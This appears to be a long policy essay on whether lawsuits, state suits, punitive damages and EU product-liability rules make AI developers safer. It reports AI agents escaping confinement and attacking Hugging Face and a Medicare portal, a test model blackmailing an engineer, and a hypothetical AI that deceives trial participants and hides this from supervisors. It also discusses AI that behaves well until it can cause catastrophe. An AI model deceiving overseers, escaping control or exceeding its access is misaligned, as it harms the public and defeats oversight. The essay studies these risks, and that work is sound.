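Courts can move quickly when a plaintiff seeks an order instead of money. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order protects one person from one known user, but it doesn't require the developer to change how the model responds to other users.

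Some newer suits concern people who never used ChatGPT. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families there allege, according to their law firm, Edelson PC, that about a dozen OpenAI employees had seen an imminent risk in Van Rootselaar's conversations months earlier and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI had banned the account but had not told the police.

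OpenAI changed its policy within weeks of the shooting, before any of these families had gone to court. In late February, after press reports about the banned account and complaints from Canadian ministers, it said it would refer more such users to the police. Altman apologised publicly in the week before the families sued, as Edelson PC (2026) acknowledges.

### What the states want

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of the company by May, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately in their own courts. The eight states have the same outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard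 and Hendrix, 2026).

The eight states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. (The complaints cover OpenAI's autonomous agents as well.)

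The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

The hardest part of a family's case is proving that the chatbot caused the death. A state suing under consumer protection law avoids this problem because it usually has to show only that the company's claims were likely to mislead consumers.

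The drawback of suing over safety claims is that the company can respond by changing the claims. If a court ruled that OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, the company could advertise less and add a warning instead of making the chatbot safer. The orders the states are seeking therefore probably matter more to safety than the penalties.

The states may also be able to make OpenAI pay far more than the families can. If OpenAI settled all 33 California cases for $10 million each, it would pay $330 million, or about 2.5% of its reported 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. Meta's settlement guarantees the states about $12 billion, though the allegations against OpenAI are different and nine states are a much smaller group.

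### What came before each product change

The table lists the main changes to ChatGPT and Character.AI for teenagers and people in distress, along with the events in the weeks or months before each change. FTC stands for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

| Product change | Lawsuits | Press, laws and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminders (August 4, 2025) | None yet over a suicide linked to ChatGPT | Press reports about users' delusions (June) |
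| ChatGPT parental controls (promised September 2, launched September 29, 2025) | Raine (August 26) | Essay by Sophie Rottenberg's mother (August 18), letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies (August 25), FTC inquiry (September 11), Senate hearing (September 16) |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors (announced October 29, 2025) | Three new suits by families (September) | FTC inquiry, California law on companion chatbots (signed October 13), Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors (October 28) |
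| ChatGPT age prediction (January 20, 2026) | Seven suits in one day (November 6), several more by January | California law takes effect (January 1) |
| Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT (announced January 29, effective February 13, 2026) | Hearing on combining the California cases (January 30) | California law takes effect (January 1) |
| ChatGPT for Teens (August 18, 2026) | Florida (June), lead lawyers approved (August) | States' trial against Meta opens the same day |

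Parental controls are the change that the Raines' lawsuit most plausibly sped up. Seven days after the complaint, OpenAI promised them, and they were among the safeguards the Raines had asked the court to order. The company may well have been working on them already, as it said, but it had not publicly given a date before.

It is still hard to separate the lawsuit's effect from that of other pressures on OpenAI. The letter from the attorneys general had arrived the day before the Raines sued, and the essay about Rottenberg had appeared the week before that. By the time the controls launched, the FTC had asked OpenAI and six other companies how their chatbots affect children, and Adam's father had testified to the Senate. The lawsuit also created some of this pressure, since few senators would have heard of Adam Raine if his parents had not sued.

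Character.AI's ban is a stronger sign of pressure, because the company lost some of its most devoted users as a result. Judge Conway's ruling meant the company would have to hand over documents and face a jury, and each new suit increased its potential losses. But the company announced the ban one day after two senators introduced a bill that would have required something similar. Nolan mentions both the lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry as background, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

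The history of GPT-4o is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the market for safety feedback. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many paying customers who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained, and OpenAI restored it for them within days. Less than three weeks later, the Raines alleged that this kind of attachment was part of what made the model dangerous. Customers' attachment kept GPT-4o available for six more months, though it was also much of the reason the families wanted the model removed.

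When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o, it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That was reason enough commercially, but the lawsuits probably made the decision easier. After a dozen people had sued over similar injuries, OpenAI could hardly have called another one unforeseeable.

The evidence that lawsuits prompted the other changes is weaker. Break reminders came before the Raines' complaint, and OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on the day of the Senate hearing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents the newest product as a continuation of these measures. The product automatically gives stronger protections to anyone the system classifies as under 18. It appeared shortly before the American school year, when a company selling a study tool would want to launch it anyway.

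Comparing companies that families sued with companies they didn't can't isolate the effect of lawsuits, because there are so few companies and they face many of the same pressures. Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025, although the families' suits over chatbot suicides had named Character Technologies, Google and OpenAI. Meta may have been learning from its competitors' lawsuits, which would strongly support the theory that a whole industry learns from litigation. But the FTC's inquiry also covered Meta, and Reuters had reported that August that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

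Another clue is what the engineers worked on. The Raines describe a danger that built up over months, which a system that checks one message at a time can easily miss. In early 2026, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It later gave ChatGPT short summaries of earlier warning signs and reported that these improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. Makers of CT scanners similarly worked on radiation doses after the accidents of 2009.

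The resemblance suggests that OpenAI learned from the deaths, but the company had Adam's conversations on its servers and could have learned the same thing without a lawsuit. OpenAI also produced these test results itself, and nobody outside the company can say whether fewer users are being harmed.

### Delay in model generations

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Since then it has released at least eleven other major models, not counting small versions and models made only for coding: o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. In that time, no court has decided whether GPT-4o was defective.

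| Event | Time since GPT-4o's launch | Major OpenAI models released since |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine dies (April 2025) | 11 months | 2 |
| His parents sue (August 2025) | 15 months | 5 |
| Judge Murphy combines the cases (February 2026) | 21 months | 7 |
| No trial date yet (December 2026) | 31 months | At least 11 |

The lawyers who asked to combine the first eight cases told the court that all eight involved the same version of ChatGPT. OpenAI retired that version ten days after Judge Murphy's order, so even an unusually fast trial would be about a model that ChatGPT no longer offers.

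OpenAI has released a major model about every 2.8 months on average. At that rate, it would release about five models in the time Garcia's case took to settle, which was less than 15 months. The older cases took two to six years from filing to a judgment or settlement, long enough for roughly 9 to 26 models.

Google has recently released models even faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. If Google kept up that pace, which it may not, it would release about 36 models during a case as quick as Garcia's.

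These counts exaggerate how quickly a lawsuit goes out of date. Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon are all versions of Gemini 4, and OpenAI has released only two whole-number generations since GPT-4o. A lesson from a lawsuit stays useful as long as new models have the same fault. The Raines object to ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike manner and its habit of agreeing with users, and a developer can carry all of these from one model to the next. A ruling about age checks could apply to every future version, but a ruling about how thoroughly OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 would be much less useful to an engineer working on GPT-6.

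A complaint is available much sooner than a ruling. The Raines published theirs four and a half months after Adam's death, and every chatbot developer could read it that day. OpenAI had released three more models by then, but it still had time to apply the lesson to the next six. If the complaint was the most useful feedback in this case, we should look for its effects in later models.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him into dark philosophical conversations over about three months, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, he had no history of mental health problems.

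OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before Habib died, so he was probably using a later model by the end. OpenAI had also begun predicting users' ages and had offered parental controls for more than six months, but the controls work only if a parent turns them on, and his father told reporters the family had never worried about ChatGPT. No court has yet tested the family's account, but if it is accurate, a year of lawsuits, inquiries and product changes after Adam Raine's death had not fixed the problem.

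## Whether liability makes companies investigate risks or hide them

To find out how often ChatGPT still fails users like Mathias Habib, OpenAI would have to search its records for conversations that went badly. The families suing the company could then ask a court to make it hand over what it found. Finding and fixing a danger may help OpenAI avoid the next lawsuit, but a written record of the danger could help the families win the current ones.

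### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits makes AI developers less willing to investigate their products and to tell anyone what they find. He says that a handful of companies employ most of the leading experts, and that some of the worst risks, such as a model that evades human control, are still poorly understood. Outsiders can't easily replace these companies' research. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities, and the groups depend on the developers for access.

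A developer's internal study can also become evidence against it. The study may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury, and it may show that the company knew about the danger, which makes punitive damages more likely. The company can cite the same study as proof that it was careful, but it can't be sure a jury will agree. Fear of bad publicity would discourage some research even if nobody could sue, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability adds to the reluctance. Regulators in other industries counteract this reluctance, for example by requiring tests or reports from car and chemical makers, but AI developers face few such requirements.

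He concludes in a summary for The ALI Adviser that liability is "actively perverse" in some respects. In 2024 he had argued in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Developers do publish unflattering studies of their own models, which is consistent with his view, since he predicts only that they would investigate and publish more if plaintiffs couldn't use the results.

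### When a test is worth running

Liability can also reward investigation, because a company that finds a danger early may avoid paying for the harm it would cause. Shavell showed in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability leads a company to learn as much about its risks as is best for society, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014).

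Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, which would cause $40 million of expected harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $10 million repair would then cut the expected harm to $10 million. Without the test, the repair isn't worth making, because the model probably has no flaw, so the expected harm is $8 million. With the test, the expected total, in millions of dollars, is

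1 + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 5

A strictly liable developer that pays for every harm would save $3 million by testing. It has to pay for the harm the flaw causes whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it gains nothing by not knowing.

The table shows what happens if some victims fail to collect, and if a record of the flaw helps them.

| What the developer expects | Its cost without the test | Its cost with the test |
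|---|---|---|
| Every harm leads to payment | $8.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 60% of harms lead to payment | $4.8 million | $4.2 million |
| 60% do, but all do if the test found the flaw | $4.8 million | $5.0 million |
| The same, and the test result doubles the damages | $4.8 million | $7.0 million |

In the last two cases the developer is better off not testing, even though testing would have led it to repair the flaw. The doubling is pessimistic, since a company that repaired most of a flaw has a good defence against punitive damages. But even without the doubling, the test costs slightly more than it saves.

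Shavell found that under negligence, a company's incentive to investigate risks depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court also considers the company's decision to investigate. American courts ask what a company should have known, so ignorance isn't automatically a defence. But if nobody ran a test, the plaintiff may still struggle to show what a reasonable one would have revealed.

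Insurance can further weaken the incentive to investigate risks. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its product is can buy cover at an average price, while a bad test result would raise its premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may therefore prefer not to know, even if the test is free and courts make no mistakes.

Ramakrishnan doubts that switching to strict liability would solve the problem. Juries would still tend to award higher damages against a company that knew about a danger. A developer could also avoid creating evidence by releasing its model for download instead of running it on servers that record how people use it. Under negligence, a court could blame the developer for choosing the riskier release, but under strict liability the developer loses only if victims can trace the harm to its model.

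### Research on asbestos and social media

In 1936, Johns-Manville and other asbestos companies began paying for research by Leroy Gardner at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on terms that let them control publication. By 1943 he had found tumours in most of a small group of mice that had breathed asbestos. He thought the result needed a better-controlled study, but he didn't get funding for one and died in 1946. The companies then had the references to cancer removed before the laboratory published its work in 1951, as David Lilienfeld recounts in *The Silence* (1991). Selikoff's study of cancer among insulation workers appeared 13 years later.

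The asbestos companies had already faced lawsuits, and a Johns-Manville lawyer, Vandiver Brown, helped manage the arrangement. But the companies also had reason to protect their sales and fear regulation, so the episode shows that companies bury research but not how much liability contributed.

A court ruling about Meta gives better evidence about motive. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not keep the communications secret. Meta said the advice was routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

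A month later, a newly unsealed filing in a lawsuit by school districts revealed a study that Meta had begun in 2020 under the name Project Mercury. In the study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts allege that Meta then ended the research and hid the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

### Lawyers in charge of the investigation

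American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, as well as material prepared for a lawsuit. A company that has suffered a cyberattack will therefore often let its lawyers hire the investigators, in the hope that a court will treat the findings as privileged. (Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a plaintiff may still be able to get the server logs.)

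*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

Several lawyers especially wanted to keep recommendations out of writing. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff can point to the other six after the next attack. Some lawyers were also less willing to request a report when the company's security had been very poor, so the companies with the most to learn may be less likely to get one.

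Legal exposure seems to have caused some of this. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over its investigators' report on a data breach. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before the ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

Interviews can't show how common these practices are, and the study didn't measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks. Engineers may learn enough from a phone call to fix the vulnerability the attackers used, but an AI developer's engineers may need to understand a failure two years and several models later, when nobody remembers the call. Liability may also not be the only cause of these practices, since some interviewees suspected that specialist law firms exaggerate the need for secrecy because it keeps them in charge.

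### What hospitals and police departments learn

Although hospitals face constant lawsuits, many have become more open about their mistakes. Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people who manage risk, claims and quality in American health care. Over 80% of the hospitals in her study had a policy of apologising to patients after an error, according to UCLA. Schwartz (2013) adds that medical staff notoriously fail to report errors, but that studies have found the threat of litigation isn't the reason.

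Openness may even reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell by about two-thirds, from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway.

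Hospitals also have legal protection that AI developers lack. Since 2005, a federal law has kept many of the safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations out of lawsuits. Hospitals' openness therefore doesn't show that liability without this protection is harmless to learning.

Most police departments learn much less from lawsuits. Eighteen of the largest American cities and counties told Schwartz that they had no records of what they spent on lawsuits involving the police, according to Marketplace's *Police don't ask* (2015). Cities often pay settlements from their general fund instead of the police budget, and departments rarely have a risk manager to study them. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, Schwartz found that officials seldom have much useful information about suits against their officers and that some departments systematically ignore it. The few departments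 that study lawsuits have discovered misconduct their own systems missed.

*Monell's Untapped Potential* (Schwartz, 2025) proposes that victims sue cities whose police departments ignore earlier lawsuits. AI developers already have more reason than police departments to take lawsuits seriously, because they pay their own damages. What they learn will still depend on whether their lawyers pass the evidence to the engineers.

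Concealment is also risky for a company that ends up in court. In Benavides v. Tesla, Tesla said it couldn't find important data about the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake. The missing data may have contributed to the jury's award of punitive damages, though we can't tell how much.

### What discovery has revealed about AI

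Even when discovery uncovers a danger, the public may not hear about it for years. Goodyear made the G159 tyre until 2003, and motorhome owners sued after crashes. Court orders and settlements kept much of the evidence secret. Federal regulators began investigating in 2017, after a judge ordered the release of Goodyear's records. They linked the tyre to eight deaths. Goodyear recalled the tyre in 2022 but maintained that it was safe.

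Hemel (2016) argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that courts produce information about how to avoid accidents when they decide who was at fault. A single company may not have enough reason to find out whether a precaution is worth its cost, even if the whole industry would benefit from knowing. When the parties settle early and in secret, nobody else gets this information. Strict liability can also reduce the information available because plaintiffs no longer need to prove carelessness, although Ramakrishnan expects many to investigate it anyway in the hope of larger awards.

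One of the most informative disclosures about AI so far came from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. In January 2026, the state filed internal emails from 2024 in which child-safety staff objected to plans for romantic chatbots, according to Reuters. Meta said the state had picked the emails selectively. Users could have seen what the chatbots said, but not that employees had warned against them.

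No injury suit against OpenAI has yet reached a trial where such evidence could come out. The complaints are already detailed, but plaintiffs write them before discovery begins, so most of the detail comes from families' copies of conversations, former employees and the press.

### OpenAI's own reports as evidence

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, according to Fortune. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight states filed complaints that week citing the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa also brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

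OpenAI's openness has therefore given the states extra evidence and may have made Iowa's claim easier to bring. It is much less clear that openness prompted the states to sue. Most of the allegations concern harms from ChatGPT's conversations, and families had been suing over some of these for more than a year, so the states would have had plenty to sue about even if OpenAI had never published an incident.

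Anthropic has also published unflattering findings. In 2025 it reported that a model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test, and the eight states didn't sue it in October 2026. But this is a poor comparison because the test involved no real victim. A fair comparison would need two developers with similar products and similar incidents, only one of which had published its incidents, and outsiders can't identify the one that didn't publish.

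Lawsuits over safety claims put a company that discloses incidents at a disadvantage, because the states can use its report of a misbehaving agent to contradict its advertising. A rival that makes the same promises but reports nothing is harder to contradict. OpenAI could protect itself by publishing fewer incident reports or by making more modest promises, but only the second would let other developers keep learning from its mistakes.

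### Protecting reports and penalising ignorance

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension if no accident or crime was involved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar voluntary, anonymous database for AI incidents. It also recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would counter the habit of keeping no written record.

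Anonymity will be harder to preserve in AI incident reports than in aviation. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an unusual failure may identify the developer, whereas thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake. NASA's incident reporting system also protects pilots mainly from the aviation regulator, while an AI developer worries about plaintiffs. A closer model is the rule that keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can still use its investigators' factual findings.

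Schwarcz and colleagues recommend something similar for cyberattacks. Investigators' work would be confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, but the company would have to disclose specific evidence about the attack. In the testing example, keeping the test result out of court would bring the developer's cost back down to $4.2 million, compared with $4.8 million if it didn't test. But a company could use the protection to hide evidence that it knew about a danger and did nothing.

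Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties for ignorance. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable. If damages doubled for a developer that hadn't tested, skipping the test in the example would cost $9.6 million, more than testing costs even in the worst case in the table. But the penalty applies only when a plaintiff wins, so it does little about harms that nobody can trace. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough.

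In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers offering developers immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. Immunity would remove much of their reason to hide findings. It would also give them less reason to fix dangers that the auditors missed, and it would leave victims unpaid unless a separate fund compensated them. The arrangement works only if the audits are reliable, and auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill may be reluctant to fail it.

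### The European Union's new rules

A new European Union directive makes companies liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, even when they are not at fault. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a company that still controls its software can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money.

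Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a victim has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Liability without fault gives a company a reason to test its product, as in Shavell's model, even though a court can't order it to produce a test it never ran. Most European countries don't award punitive damages, so a test result is less likely to multiply what the company owes. However, under the EU's product liability directive, a company can generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This standard covers knowledge in general, not just the company's own, but a few AI developers do much of the relevant research, so they may be able to preserve the defence by not investigating.

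Member states have to write the directive into their own laws, and not all will be ready. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Austria's draft law was open for comment until November 12, 2026, and by December 4 the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country adopts it, so an Austrian victim may have to rely on the old law for a while. But courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

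The directive also doesn't cover harm from a model still in internal testing, because the model hasn't reached the market. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents, including some during testing, have renewed calls for such a law. European lawmakers are split over whether to revive the proposal, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

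## Lawsuits over near misses and harms that have not yet happened

Most of the agent incidents that revived this debate in Europe were near misses, which did little harm but revealed a risk of much greater harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't seem to have injured anyone, but agents with the same abilities could do far more damage in a hospital's network.

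A developer can learn from a lawsuit only if someone is left to bring one. For the largest dangers, this means a smaller harm has to come first, people have to notice it, and it has to share a cause with the larger danger. A chatbot giving the wrong train time is a small, visible failure, but correcting it does nothing to stop an agent from attacking a power grid.

Tort law also ordinarily requires an injury. In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997), a railway worker had spent about an hour a day for three years covered in dust containing asbestos, but he wasn't ill. The US Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't recover damages for his fear of cancer. If an AI agent nearly shuts down a hospital but causes no loss, probably nobody can sue for damages.

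### Whether smaller harms will come first

There are good reasons to expect some warnings. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests that an AI system might try something harmful before it is capable enough to succeed. Its goal might be so narrow that being caught afterwards wouldn't matter. A system with more ambitious goals might also act early, because its developer could change those goals if it waited. Since millions of people use the leading models, even a rare fault should show up somewhere.

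The main reason to doubt that smaller failures will give useful warnings is that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to do much greater harm. Misuse may not produce useful warnings either. If terrorists use a model to help build a biological weapon, their failed attempts may stay secret, and the first attack that anyone notices could kill thousands of people. Weil admits that he doesn't know how often there would be smaller failures related to the catastrophic ones.

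He doesn't think we need many warnings, though, as long as each dangerous system is likely to cause a smaller harm before a catastrophe. If the law is clear in advance, it could even work without any warnings, because companies that expected to pay for near misses would take care to avoid them.

### Weil's punitive damages

Compensatory damages can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave no working courts. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can afford to compensate, but that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

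His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures them and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug makes 100 of them ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

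0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company would pay about 200 times the harm it had actually done.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money among plaintiffs:

S = N × (Cₚ ÷ Cₜ) × (Eₚ ÷ Eₐ)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. Cₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and Cₜ is the total payable harm the company could have expected to cause. Eₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. Eₐ is the average of this measure across all payable harm.

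Suppose the system also made $10 million of billing mistakes with an Eₚ of 0.2, and the injuries to trial participants had an Eₚ of 1, for an average of 0.6. The participants would share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the people who were billed wrongly would share the other $330 million or so. The company would therefore have the strongest reason to prevent the kind of failure that could turn into a catastrophe.

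However, $2 billion is the right total only if the system was certain to cause a harm the company would have to pay for. If the chance of a near miss was 10%, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion, so the award would have to be ten times larger.

| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed in each |
|---|---|---|
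| 100% | 500 | $2 billion |
| 10% | 50 | $20 billion |
| 1% | 5 | $200 billion |

Weil's formula makes this correction if Cₜ is the harm the company could have expected in advance. But he also suggests that a court could estimate Cₜ from the harm the system actually did. That would bring the award back to $2 billion, and the company would pay too little on average.

The table also shows why rare warnings are a problem. The fewer there are, the larger each award must be, and Trout thinks insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Few companies could pay $200 billion. Weil makes the same point in *Your AI Breaks It?*. If there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest payable award. If that award is $20 billion, they can cover a $20 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 warnings, but only a $200 billion one with ten.

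### Objections to the proposal

Current American law would block most of these awards, because a developer that followed normal industry practice has usually not acted with the malice or recklessness that courts require. The Supreme Court also said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. In the clinical trial, nine times the compensation would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion.

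There is some precedent for going higher. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But TXO had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil wants courts to charge careful companies too.

Weil replies that punitive damages should make up for compensatory damages that deter too little, whether or not the defendant acted with malice. State courts have the power to drop the malice requirement, but he told AXRP that he doesn't expect them to and has more hope for legislatures. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fairness. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, considers the size of this change a serious weakness because it would affect all of tort law.

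Another objection is that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. If one expert says 2% and another says 1 in 10,000, a $1 trillion catastrophe justifies either $20 billion or $100 million in damages. Weil proposes that researchers test whether a model is capable of causing each kind of disaster and, if it is, how likely it is to do so. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum figure, because the tests may miss disasters that nobody thought of.

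Weil also points out that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to guess the risk before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can study an actual failure. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because under Weil's own rule the jury has to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before deployment. Jurors may use the failure as evidence of what the company should have known, but they mustn't blame the company for what nobody could have known, and that distinction is hard to keep in mind after hearing from 100 sick people.

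Trout expects awards to be so erratic that companies learn little from them about what to fix, so a developer might prefer to spend its money on lawyers. Weil answers that awards can be rough as long as juries don't lean consistently in one direction, since companies respond to the average they expect to pay. Weil's argument holds only for companies that can pay every award. Suppose half of juries would award nothing and the other half $4 billion. The average is the correct $2 billion, but a developer with $1 billion would pay only $500 million on average. If every jury awarded $2 billion, the developer would pay its full $1 billion, so unpredictable juries halve its incentive.

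Companies might also prevent the small harms that warn of a large risk without reducing the risk itself. A developer could train its model not to deceive trial participants but leave it just as likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher. Weil designed the formula to discourage this. If the developer cut injured participants from 100 to 50 without reducing the large risk, compensation would fall to $5 million, but punitive damages would stay at $2 billion, or $40 million per injured participant.

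That protection disappears if the developer prevents every small injury, because nobody can then sue. It would also disappear under a limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, since halving the compensation would halve the largest punitive award the court could make. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this kind of failure. If warnings prove unlikely, he thinks we may need a backstop, such as requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

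### The agent incidents of 2026

Recent incidents partly test whether warnings arrive and whether developers notice them. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed.

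OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the attack by July 22. A week later, the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the agent had also compromised an account there (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). *OpenAI Finds More AI Agents Have Broken Confinement* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes further escapes that OpenAI found while investigating. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company waited weeks to reveal that an agent had taken over a German forum.

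An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. Most of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by October 16 also dated from May or June, according to Fortune.

| Incident | Occurred | OpenAI discovered it | Became public | Earliest known lawsuit to cite it |
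|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | July, from Hugging Face | By July 22 | October 14 (state suits) |
| Breach of Medicare portal | June | Apparently after the July attack, by September | September 23 | By November 12 (Public Citizen and others) |
| The 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Some during the investigation after July | By October 16 | By November 16 (California, over the wider pattern) |

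These dates support the view that smaller harms will come first. The incidents did limited damage but revealed an ability that could do much more harm. The first known lawsuit to mention the Hugging Face attack came 12 weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the attack, which is quick for a court case.

But most of the published cases happened before the July attack, so OpenAI already had warnings that it either didn't see or didn't act on. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. A message from the victim, Hugging Face, finally alerted the company. Hugging Face is a technology company that could recognise an attack, trace it and contact the developer, whereas a small clinic might never have known it had been attacked.

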